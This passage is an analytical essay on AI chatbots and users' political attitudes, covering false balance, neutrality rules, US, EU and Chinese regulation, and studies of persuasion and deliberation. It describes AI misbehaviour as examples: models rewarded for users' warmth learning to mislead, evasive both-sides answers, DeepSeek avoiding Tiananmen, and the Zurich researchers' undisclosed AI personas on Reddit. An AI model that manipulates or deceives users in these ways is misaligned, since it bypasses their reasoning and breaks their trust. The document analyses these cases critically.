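In February 2024, as Hall recounts in *AI's Political Architecture*, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini's answer was that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Google soon fixed that answer. This was false balance, which means presenting a weak position as equal to a strong one. It misleads people even if every sentence is true, because the layout of the answer suggests that the evidence is evenly split.

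American broadcasting had a similar problem under the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it gave airtime to fringe opinions and led stations to avoid controversial issues altogether.

A chatbot can also give a balanced answer where it ought to be direct. Fisher, Appel and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they thought needed no balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. These models are old, and GPT-4o labeled the answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a model that has learned to present both sides on gun control may well do the same on slavery.

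A better rule would separate questions that evidence can settle from those it can't. If a user asks whether human activity causes climate change, a model should say that it is the main cause of recent warming. If the user asks whether the country should tax carbon, the model should set out the competing arguments, because people who accept the same science can disagree about costs and fairness. Even-handedness then means applying the same standard of evidence to everyone. A developer can test this with facts that are unwelcome to different camps. A model that states the facts about warming clearly should be just as clear in telling opponents of nuclear power that it has caused far fewer deaths per unit of energy than coal.

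Developers also have to make sure their own tests don't penalize models for following this rule. If a paired-prompt test asks for one explanation of why humans cause warming and another of why they don't, a grader looking for equal quality will mark down a model that answers accurately. Developers should drop such pairs or grade for accuracy first.

People will dispute which questions the evidence has settled. Hall calls separating settled questions from open ones enormously difficult and suggests that companies begin by being transparent about how they do it. Wherever they draw the line, their answers will shift some groups' attitudes more than others'. A plain statement about warming will mostly shift the views of people who doubted it, and in the United States more of those people are Republicans. A developer can foresee this and still have no reason to make the statement vaguer.

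### A test for disguised attitude targets

A rule about text can have a hidden attitude target that even its writers sometimes don't notice. One test is whether the developer would keep the rule if it changed nobody's attitudes. The rule from the previous section, that every political answer should mention a likeable supporter of the other party, fails this test because the mention would only be a digression if it didn't make users warmer toward the other side.

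A rule requiring balanced answers usually isn't an attempt to shape attitudes, because a developer can want to give both sides a fair hearing even if no reader's opinion changes. It is such an attempt if the developer chose balance only for its effect on animosity, so two companies can publish the same rule when only one of them is trying to change what users feel.

Rules about neutral terminology are harder to classify. Suppose a rule requires a model to write "estate tax" instead of "death tax." There would be much less point in avoiding loaded words if they had no effect on anyone, so this innocent rule seems to fail the test. But its purpose is to keep the wording from pushing readers either way, whereas the likeable-supporter rule is meant to push them. A second test is whether the developer would keep the rule if its effect ran in the opposite direction. A developer who would be equally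 quick to replace a term loaded in favor of the tax passes this test, but one who only removes words that hurt one party does not.

Whether a rule about hostile language passes depends on whose language it governs. A rule against the model insulting Republicans or Democrats passes easily, because courtesy is reason enough for it, whatever its effect on polarization. Suppose a user asks for help with an angry letter to her senator, and a rule makes the model tone it down without being asked. That rule fails if the developer's only reason for it is to make the country calmer. Cutting the insults from a summary of a politician's speech is even worse, because it might well make readers feel warmer towards him by hiding what he said.

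A company could give whatever answer makes it look good, so its conduct is more informative. An auditor could ask which survey results have led the company to change a rule, and whether it has ever chosen between two equally fair models based on how their users felt afterwards. Fisher, Appel and colleagues are right that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent, but AI developers write down much of theirs in rewards, grading instructions and release criteria.

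### What to do about a shift

The two approaches still differ most when a developer discovers an effect on users' attitudes. Suppose a survey finds that the briefing has moved users 3 points towards supporting a rifle ban. A developer with a zero-change target would treat that shift as an error, while one following an output norm would treat it as a reason to reread the briefing. If the briefing left out a strong argument against a ban, the second developer would add it. If critics from both sides find nothing missing or unfair, that developer can leave the briefing alone, even though it will keep changing readers' minds.

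Grading a model's answers means it isn't rewarded for changing users' attitudes, but users can still be exposed to a slant that the graders share. Training on human ratings may have made some models more partisan. In Potter and colleagues' simulated election, the version of Mixtral that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions chose Biden 47 times out of 100, while the finished version chose him every time. They couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible. If the people or models that score answers find one side's assumptions too obvious to notice, they will pass answers built on those assumptions. A survey of users' attitudes could give the first sign of this problem, as long as the developer responds by rereading the answers rather than using the survey results to reward the next model.

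## May governments or companies choose which civic attitudes AI promotes?

Civic attitudes are the attitudes people need to govern themselves together, such as tolerance, respect for opponents and willingness to accept losing an election. States have long tried to teach them in schools, and philosophers disagree about whether a free country may do so. Their arguments are about children, but many also apply to a government or company that wants AI to make adults less hostile to each other.

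### Can a state teach its citizens to approve of it?

Liberal theories of government usually hold that a state's authority depends, at least partly, on the free consent of the people it governs. In "Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy" (1998), the philosopher Harry Brighouse argued that this creates a problem for civic education. If schools make children loyal to the country's institutions before the children can judge them, the state has partly produced the support they give as adults, so it can't cite that support as evidence that its citizens freely accept its authority.

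Suppose that 60% of a country's adults approve of its system of government, and that after a generation of patriotic lessons 75% do. The system may have improved, or the lessons may have worked. By giving the lessons, the state has made approval ratings a less reliable way to tell whether the system improved.

Brighouse wanted schools to teach the skills people need to examine their own commitments, such as recognizing a bad argument, but to let students decide whether to use those skills. He would also allow lessons in civic values if they encouraged children to criticize those values.

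Amy Gutmann had given the state more authority in *Democratic Education* (1987). She argued that a democracy has to pass itself on to the next generation, and that its citizens are entitled to decide together how to do that, including which character traits to teach. But she held that the state may not deny any child an adequate education, and that neither the state nor any group within it may use education to stifle rational discussion of competing views about how to live and how to run a society. A majority could therefore have schools teach mutual respect, but could not have them hide the arguments against it.

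In *Liberal Purposes* (1991), William Galston argued that liberal democracies depend on virtues such as tolerance and respect for the law, which people don't acquire automatically. He thought careful historians tend to complicate a country's story, so civic education needed a nobler version with heroes worth imitating. He also thought the state had no right to make children skeptical of their parents' way of life.

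Brighouse's objection is hardest for Galston to answer, because teaching a heroic history builds loyalty partly by leaving things out. Gutmann can reply that students who have heard the competing arguments can later withdraw their consent. But a majority decides what counts as a virtue, and the students it educates will form the next majority.

### When the student is an adult

The main justification for civic education is that children need it. They start without political views, and somebody will shape those views whether or not the state does. But an adult who asks a chatbot about gun control already has political views and can vote. Galston may be right that a country needs its citizens to be tolerant, but it doesn't follow that anyone may make adults tolerant without their consent.

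Brighouse's argument applies with more force to adults, because the state needs their consent now. A state that teaches loyalty in schools waits years to benefit from it, whereas a government that could adjust the country's chatbots might benefit at the next election.

An attitude target that made people warmer towards the other party would also make some of them warmer towards the government, because for anyone who voted for the losing side, the other party is the one in power. Under a Republican president, for example, Democrats who became warmer towards Republicans would become warmer towards the people governing them. The target would help whoever held office even though it treated both parties alike, so a government has an especially poor claim to set it.

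Gutmann's ban on stifling discussion also applies, and it would rule out the flattering reply that left out some Republicans' votes against gun-safety bills. Her claim that citizens may decide together which virtues to teach gives a company much less support, because its executives don't answer to voters as school boards and legislatures do.

Adults have a protection that children lack, because they can close the chatbot, while children generally have to attend school. But a user who asked about a bill may not realize that she is getting a lesson in tolerance, whereas a student knows that she is in a civics class. Brighouse's remedy suggests that a more defensible lesson would be open about its purpose and give the user the best case against the attitude it promotes.

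### Answers, methods and opinions

Governments have started to write rules for AI that bear on citizens' opinions, and the rules differ in what they govern. The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. *Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act bans certain ways of influencing people. China has rules for generative AI in general and for services that imitate human companions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, already protects opinions directly.

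| Rule | What it governs | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2025 | Answers, and what developers intend | Models shall be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Methods of influence | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Answers | "uphold the Core Socialist Values" |
| China's draft on human-like services, 2025 | Methods and design goals | Controlling users' psychology may not be a design goal |
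| International Covenant, Article 19(1) | Opinions | "the right to hold opinions without interference" |

Most of these rules are output norms or limits on methods, and none requires an AI system to produce a particular change in what users feel. But a state can write a rule about answers with an attitude in mind, and if the rule is vague, officials can decide later which attitude it should promote.

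### Washington as a customer

President Trump's order requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

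The word "intentionally" makes this a demand for neutral aims. A model that leans left because of its training data doesn't obviously break the rule, but one that a company has deliberately trained to favor a party does. The exception for visible judgments also lets vendors comply by being open, for example by disclosing the system prompt. A company could perhaps even sell an agency a chatbot designed to reduce polarization, if users could easily find out its purpose.

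The order itself isn't neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma, and its definition of DEI in AI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an agency employee asks whether unconscious bias affects hiring, truth-seeking requires the model to describe the evidence, including its weaknesses. A vendor worried about its contract might prefer a model that plays down the concept, but that would also be a political slant.

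The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI." Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If an agency needs more, it can request the results of bias tests. Vought's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic's even-handedness test does.

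Agencies also have to make compliance a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The instructions don't apply to national security systems, although agencies are encouraged to follow them there where practicable. They expire after two years unless the office extends them. Hickok (2026) criticizes them as too lenient, because they let vendors evaluate themselves and provide weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

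Individual agencies have since written contract terms. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the Defense Department gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer appears to break the principles. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, took a milder approach after two rounds of public comment. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the agency's new clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles," along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments." Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and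 that formal rulemaking is still to come.

However, the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to label content they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause was less open to political misuse than the drafts, but still gave an official some room to coerce a vendor.

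EPIC, a privacy organization, and its partners had made a similar objection to an earlier draft, which didn't define neutrality but let the government judge it with its own benchmarks. There is no agreed test for what counts as "ideological," so the rule's meaning depends on who applies it. An official who can end a contract can therefore impose an attitude without putting it in writing.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

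Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the Act says little about whether a political answer must be balanced. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that several conditions must all hold for the ban to apply. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

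The European Commission adopted guidelines on the bans in February 2025, but the guidelines aren't binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, manipulative techniques are designed to influence, alter or control someone's behavior, or objectively aim to. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people or has that effect. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions.

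The flattering reply shows how narrow the ban is. Its misleading selection of facts could count as deceptive, and it makes the Democrat less able to judge which party blocked gun-safety bills. But warmer feelings aren't behavior, and she may still vote and argue as she would have. Harm is an even bigger obstacle to applying the ban. The European Commission's *Recital 29* singles out harms to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and six degrees of warmth towards Republicans hardly fits any of them.

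Training on attitudes also makes the word "purposefully" hard to apply. If a company rewards a model for warmer ratings and the model learns to mislead people, nobody chose the misleading technique. The guidelines' phrase about what a technique objectively aims at may be broad enough to cover this. The Act also counts effects as well as objectives, so the company couldn't defend itself just by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behavior, though it could still win if the harm requirement isn't met.

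An annex to the Act comes closer to regulating an attitude target itself. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if their developers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Such systems are allowed, but they carry duties such as risk management and record-keeping. A chatbot built only to reduce hostility would not fall into this category unless its developer intended it to change how people vote by making them calmer.

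### China's required values

China's 2023 generative AI measures, which apply to services offered to the public, require providers and users to uphold the Core Socialist Values. The measures prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They also require steps to prevent discrimination and make generated content more accurate.

This requirement looks like an attitude target, although it is written as a rule about answers. The test from the previous section asks whether the rule's author would keep it if it changed nobody's attitudes. The state promotes the Core Socialist Values as values for citizens to hold, and a government that didn't care what citizens believed would have little reason to require them.

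Harmony and friendliness, two of the twelve official values, sound much like what depolarization researchers want, and most people would be glad to have friendly neighbors. The problem is who requires these values and what else comes with them. At a 2025 meeting described by the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, speakers noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models tended to avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre or the mass detention of Uighurs. If a chatbot keeps people friendly towards the state by not telling them about a massacre, their friendliness doesn't show whether they consent to the state's rule.

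China's 2026 rules on human-like services cover AI that simulates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft repeated the requirement about values but also addressed methods. It banned emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, and it barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. A rule about design goals can apply to a model's reward before the model has written any bad answers, which neither Article 5 nor a test of paired prompts is designed to do. The draft oddly protected users from providers that wanted to control their minds while requiring those providers to promote the state's values to them.

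### Freedom to hold an opinion

International human rights law protects what people think more strongly than what they say. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, and Article 19(1) protects the right to hold opinions. Article 19 lets governments restrict expression for purposes such as protecting other people's reputations or national security, if the restrictions are lawful and necessary, but it has no such exception for holding an opinion. A good cause such as social peace can therefore sometimes justify limiting speech, but it can't justify interfering with opinions.

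The answer then depends on what counts as interference. If any influence counted, schools, election campaigns and health warnings would all violate human rights. Coercion clearly counts, since the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, wrote in 2011 that the treaty prohibits any effort to coerce people into holding or not holding an opinion. Manipulation is a harder case. In a 2021 report to the UN, Ahmed Shaheed, then the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, included freedom from the "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts in the right. That phrase doesn't settle which alterations are impermissible, but the line is probably close to the one between manipulation and other influence in the accounts discussed earlier.

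A state might stay on the right side of that line if it required chatbots to make citizens warmer towards each other by giving them accurate information. It would have trouble showing that it had done so if it rewarded chatbots for warmer ratings regardless of what produced them.

The treaty is also hard to enforce. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main provisions can't be used directly in American courts, and China has signed it without ratifying it. The treaty binds states, not companies. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to respect human rights, but they are not a treaty. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, four legal scholars and computer scientists (Mor, Abend and colleagues) regret that Anthropic's current constitution for Claude never uses the term "human rights," though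 an earlier version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They argue that such sources would have given a product used around the world an internationally legitimate foundation.

### The state as regulator and the state as buyer

In the United States, the main legal limit on the government's power to choose which civic attitudes AI promotes is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 1943, the Supreme Court ruled that public schools couldn't force children to salute the flag, because no official may prescribe "what shall be orthodox in politics." Schools could still teach patriotism.

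The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told the meeting at the Hoover Institution that a law mandating neutral AI models would likely violate the First Amendment. He thought the amendment probably protects most of what models produce, including false statements that aren't libelous. This is one scholar's view, taken from a summary of remarks made before Trump signed his order, but a government defending such a law would have to overcome a recent precedent. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance." It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech, because the developer doesn't write them or read them before the user does.

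If a law requiring chatbots to give neutral answers is unlikely to survive a legal challenge, a law requiring them to promote warmer attitudes among citizens should be even less likely to. The government would have to defend both its control over what chatbots say and the attitude it wanted people to adopt.

A government has more freedom to set requirements for the AI models it buys than to regulate the ones other people use. The order relies on the government's duty as a customer, and says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace." An agency that pays for a chatbot to answer questions about veterans' benefits can insist on accurate, nonpartisan answers, just as it can insist on the wording of its own leaflets.

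The government's power as a buyer also has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the program. By analogy, a contract clause about the answers federal employees receive is probably safe, but one that made a vendor change the model it sells to everyone else would be easier to challenge.

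The distinction is difficult to maintain in practice because companies often train one model and sell it to many customers. Retraining it to satisfy the largest customer can change it for all of them. Trump seemed to welcome this when he signed the order. *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (Axios, 2025) reports that he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology." Companies aren't legally required to do so, but the federal government is a customer with a great deal of money to spend.

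Companies can keep a government's preferences out of the public product by building separate versions. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) report in *The Code Is Not the Law* that an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution." With separate versions, however, the public can't learn from the published rules how a government's model will behave.

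### What customers' choices can justify

The First Amendment restricts the government, not companies. A company that designed its chatbot to promote a civic attitude would break no constitutional rule, and the amendment might even protect its right to do so. But that legal right wouldn't make it legitimate for the company to try to shape the attitudes of millions of people.

Companies can reply that nobody has to use their products. A free country has conservative and socialist newspapers, and readers choose between them. Several participants in the meeting at the Hoover Institution expected a similar market for AI, with models of different political leanings and published measurements of each one's slant. They recognized that this could create echo chambers, but preferred it to a few companies imposing their beliefs. David Rozado, a researcher at the meeting, had already built a left-leaning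 model, a right-leaning one and a third, "depolarizing GPT," designed to give centrist answers. Someone who chooses the third model has a much weaker complaint about being depolarized than someone whose usual chatbot suddenly changed.

This defense depends on customers knowing what they are choosing, having real alternatives, and being able to leave. Covert bias of the kind Phan and colleagues measured is hard for a single user to notice, and most of the popular models have leaned the same way. Klaassen and Schroeder point out that a university, hospital or newsroom may build essential work around Claude and have little recourse when Anthropic revises the rules. These institutions' employees and patients never chose the model.

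Even well-informed customers consent only to what they chose, so someone who subscribes to a chatbot for help with spreadsheets hasn't consented to depolarization. Sales are also a poor measure of a product's effects on other people. Users might happily pay for a chatbot that made them angrier, so a company that defends its civic aims by citing its sales would have to accept the opposite aims of a competitor that sold more.

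### What published rules add

Publishing the rules helps people make better-informed choices. OpenAI defends its Model Spec as a way to hold the company to account. When ChatGPT gives a strange political answer, outsiders can check whether the company intended it or the model malfunctioned. A company with public rules also has to change them openly. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimizing answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. A civic goal that mainly served the country would fit awkwardly with that commitment, because OpenAI would have to show that having warmer feelings made the user better off.

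OpenAI has a good answer to people who would prefer companies to have no values. If the company wrote no rules for how its model should behave, it would leave the model to decide questions that have no universally accepted answer and that greater intelligence doesn't settle.

This argument works well for output norms, because every answer needs some content and tone, but not for attitude targets. A company must decide whether its AI should mention the arguments against a rifle ban, but it doesn't have to decide how warmly users should feel about Republicans.

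### A constitution without a public

Klaassen and Schroeder criticize Anthropic's choice of the word "constitution." They argue that a constitution in public law protects the people subject to it and divides power, with different people writing, enforcing and interpreting the laws. Anthropic, by contrast, writes its document, trains Claude on it, revises it and decides how it affects the product. In their words, the name borrows "the aura of public legitimacy without accepting the burden of public accountability." They add that, in practice, contracts and usage policies bind developers and users, and the company can amend those too.

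*Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, examined whom Anthropic had consulted on Claude's constitution. The company credits its drafting team and, by their count, 17 outside commenters. From public sources, they concluded that nearly all 17 were men, all were based in the United States or Europe, and none was a human rights expert, though they warn that these descriptions are approximate. David Jay, who reviewed the constitution for them, called it "a document about values, but not about governance," because it describes what Claude should care about but not how anyone outside the company could contest or change those values.

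The preference for judgment over strict rules adds to the concern. Mor and colleagues explain that the choice between rules and broad standards distributes power. Clear rules let whoever writes them decide in advance, while standards such as "be balanced where relevant" leave much of the decision to whoever applies them. In a legal system, that would usually be an independent judge. Here it is Claude, whose judgment Anthropic trains, so the company has power over both how the standards are written and how they are applied.

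Anthropic has a reasonable defense for calling the document a constitution. In the text, the company acknowledges that the legal sense of the word can mislead, and explains that it means something closer to what "constitutes" Claude. The document also ranks the company's priorities openly and gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on safety. Mor and colleagues count this openness as a positive step, partly because it covers matters that a company might find uncomfortable to discuss. Anthropic also invited outside criticism when it published the document, so some of the objections are responses to that invitation.

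The defense shows that Anthropic has been more candid than it had to be, but it doesn't give the company authority over anybody's civic attitudes. It is better for a landlord to post the house rules than to keep them secret, but posting them doesn't entitle him to decide how the tenants should feel about each other.

### Asking the public

If companies lack public authority, they could try to gain some by consulting people. Some methods, such as feedback forms, reach only those who care enough to write. Government agencies have the same problem when they invite comments. GSA received more than 75 comments on its draft in the summer of 2026, but many came from vendors and advocacy groups, so they were hardly representative of the country. The comments still led to substantial changes, and the agency has promised another comment period before it makes the clause a formal regulation.

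A representative sample avoids some of this self-selection. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and emphasized objectivity more. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed some of its rules in response. Both companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the results.

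Assemblies could go further. At the meeting at the Hoover Institution, Alice Siu and Bailey Flanigan discussed recruiting users instead of executives to make controversial decisions for technology platforms. That would come closest to Gutmann's idea of citizens deciding together, especially if a company committed in advance to follow the result. Someone would still have to choose which countries the members come from. A panel of Americans has no obvious authority over what a chatbot tells people in Kenya or India, and a worldwide panel would include people who live under governments that punish dissent.

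Consultation also supports some decisions better than others. Suppose 80% of a well-run assembly votes for the chatbot to present both sides of the debate over rifles. The other 20% have lost an ordinary democratic vote about a shared product that needs some default. Now suppose the same 80% votes for the chatbot to make everyone less angry at the other party. The minority may include people whose anger is a considered response to how that party has treated them. The right to hold an opinion protects them from majorities as well as from governments, and no vote by others can replace their own consent.

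## When could an attitude target be acceptable?

A developer could overcome the presumption against attitude targets with strong enough evidence and the user's agreement. Researchers have built a chatbot to change people's minds in a way few would object to. Comparing it with experiments that angered the people involved helps show which conditions matter.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

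In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran two experiments with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described their theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave the description to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest GPT model, and told it to persuade the participant to give up the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

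The conversations reduced belief by about 20% among 2,044 believers, equivalent to a fall from 80 to about 64. The effect remained two months later, and belief in conspiracy theories the conversations hadn't covered also fell. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, warmth towards the other party had mostly faded after a month.

In the magazine article *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, Costello and colleagues give the example of people who doubt that hijacked planes brought down the World Trade Center. These people often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees, then explains that the fuel burns hot enough to more than halve the steel's strength, which is enough to make a tower collapse.

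The chatbot was also accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of its claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. The persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues studied were much less accurate, perhaps because they sometimes ran out of good evidence for their assigned policies.

*Science*, which published the study, later warned readers about errors in it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the published analysis didn't apply the screening criteria as the paper described, and that a coding mistake had put stray rows into the public data. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size, and they released corrected data in September 2026. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan offers more independent support, telling Retraction Watch that he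 and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the method on recent events, about which little debunking material existed. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the 1,514 participants suspected a conspiracy behind either the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about cats and dogs, and was at least five times as effective as a fact sheet. It warned against jumping to conclusions when it had little evidence to offer, so a chatbot can change minds even when it admits that it doesn't know something.

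*Just the Facts* (2026) investigates why the conversations work, using eight versions of the conversation and 1,297 participants. The effect held up when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, when they halved the length of its replies, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

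The effect also held when Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them. A rule about giving people relevant facts therefore seems to achieve much the same as the attitude target they had put in its instructions, which weakens the argument for attitude targets even in their most favorable case. The study also doesn't show that an attitude *reward* would be safe, because they never trained the chatbot on belief ratings.

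Even a good correction does only part of what someone who cares about epistemic autonomy would want, because the person corrected may be no better at spotting the next false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports this result for similar conversations.

### Why a feeling is harder to correct

Costello and colleagues think the theory is wrong because of the facts about steel, and the chatbot tells the participant those same facts. The participant can therefore judge the reasons that justify changing his mind.

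The benefits of a calmer country may give a company a reason to want Democrats to like Republicans, but they aren't evidence that Republicans are likeable. Similarly, a cash prize for believing in ghosts would be no evidence that ghosts exist. Philosophers call such benefits reasons of the wrong kind.

Feelings also lack a correct value for a developer to aim at. Suppose a Democrat thinks that 60% of Republicans want to abolish background checks for gun buyers, and good polls put the figure at 20%. (These numbers are invented.) A developer could reward a chatbot for making her estimate more accurate:

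> reward = error before − error after

If an honest conversation brings her estimate down to 25%, her error falls from 40 points to 5, and the reward is 35. If a flattering conversation convinces her that no Republican wants this, her error is 20, and the reward is 20. A reward for warmth might well have favored the flattering conversation. Rewarding accuracy is still an attitude target, and a model could lead her to the right number with a false story. But it would no longer be rewarded for making Republicans seem better than they are.

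Some feelings rest on false beliefs, so a correction can change both. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had a chatbot debunk conspiracy theories about Jews with people who believed them. Rand (2025) explains in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* that the researchers also tested whether people's attitudes toward Jews improved, and according to the title, antisemitism fell. If a man dislikes Jews because he thinks they secretly control the media, and evidence removes both the belief and the dislike, nobody has bypassed his reasoning.

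Beliefs tied to a political party can respond to facts too. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), accurate information made Republicans more confident that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud, and more confident in American elections generally. This increase is good only because the information was accurate, and the same increase would be bad in a country that rigs its elections.

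It is usually harder to tell how much of someone's dislike of a party rests on a mistake. The Democrat may learn that she was wrong about background checks and still loathe Republicans over abortion. An honest correction should reduce only the dislike that rested on her mistake, but a thermometer rating measures her dislike as a whole.

### Did the Habermas Machine have an attitude target?

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down an opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. Members then rank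 the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner, and the machine revises it.

Suppose five people discuss rifles. Two prefer a ban, then licensing, then no change. Two others prefer no change, then licensing, then a ban. The fifth prefers licensing, then a ban. A statement in favor of licensing beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins the election even though only one person ranks it first.

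Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The paper's summary describes the goal as "maximizing group approval ratings," and approval here is a judgment of a text, as in Stray's survey method. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which seems like depolarization, at least on the issues, but that was a result rather than the stated goal.

A system could get more approval either by writing a statement that suits people better or by changing people until they like what it wrote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a training method that mostly rules out changing people. The reward model is trained on participants' rankings and predicts each participant's ranking from the opinion they have already written. No draft can change that opinion, so the system earns no extra reward for changing people's views. If the system had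 instead been trained on final approval after several rounds, an early statement could have earned reward by making participants easier to please later.

The machine therefore had no attitude target, and the convergence was a side effect that the researchers measured but didn't reward. Approval is still an imperfect proxy. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements with little content.

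It is also less clear why people moved closer together than why DebunkBot, Costello and colleagues' chatbot, changed minds. According to a system card for the machine in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine only looks for common ground among people who are already informed and doesn't inform them itself. The participants may have found one another's reasons convincing, or they may have conformed. They almost never reported unwanted pressure, but people can miss an influence they aren't looking for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses critics who think endorsement isn't enough and participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

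### Two experiments without informed consent

In April 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months. The researchers used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, including a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, they first used another model to guess personal details about the user, such as age and politics, from that user's earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

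People go to this forum to have their views challenged and award a point to anyone who changes their mind, so in a sense they had chosen the goal. Many were still furious, because they had agreed to hear arguments from other people, not invented life stories from a machine. The pretense may not have been necessary for persuasion, since *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) suggests that the debunking effect doesn't depend on whether people think they are talking to a machine.

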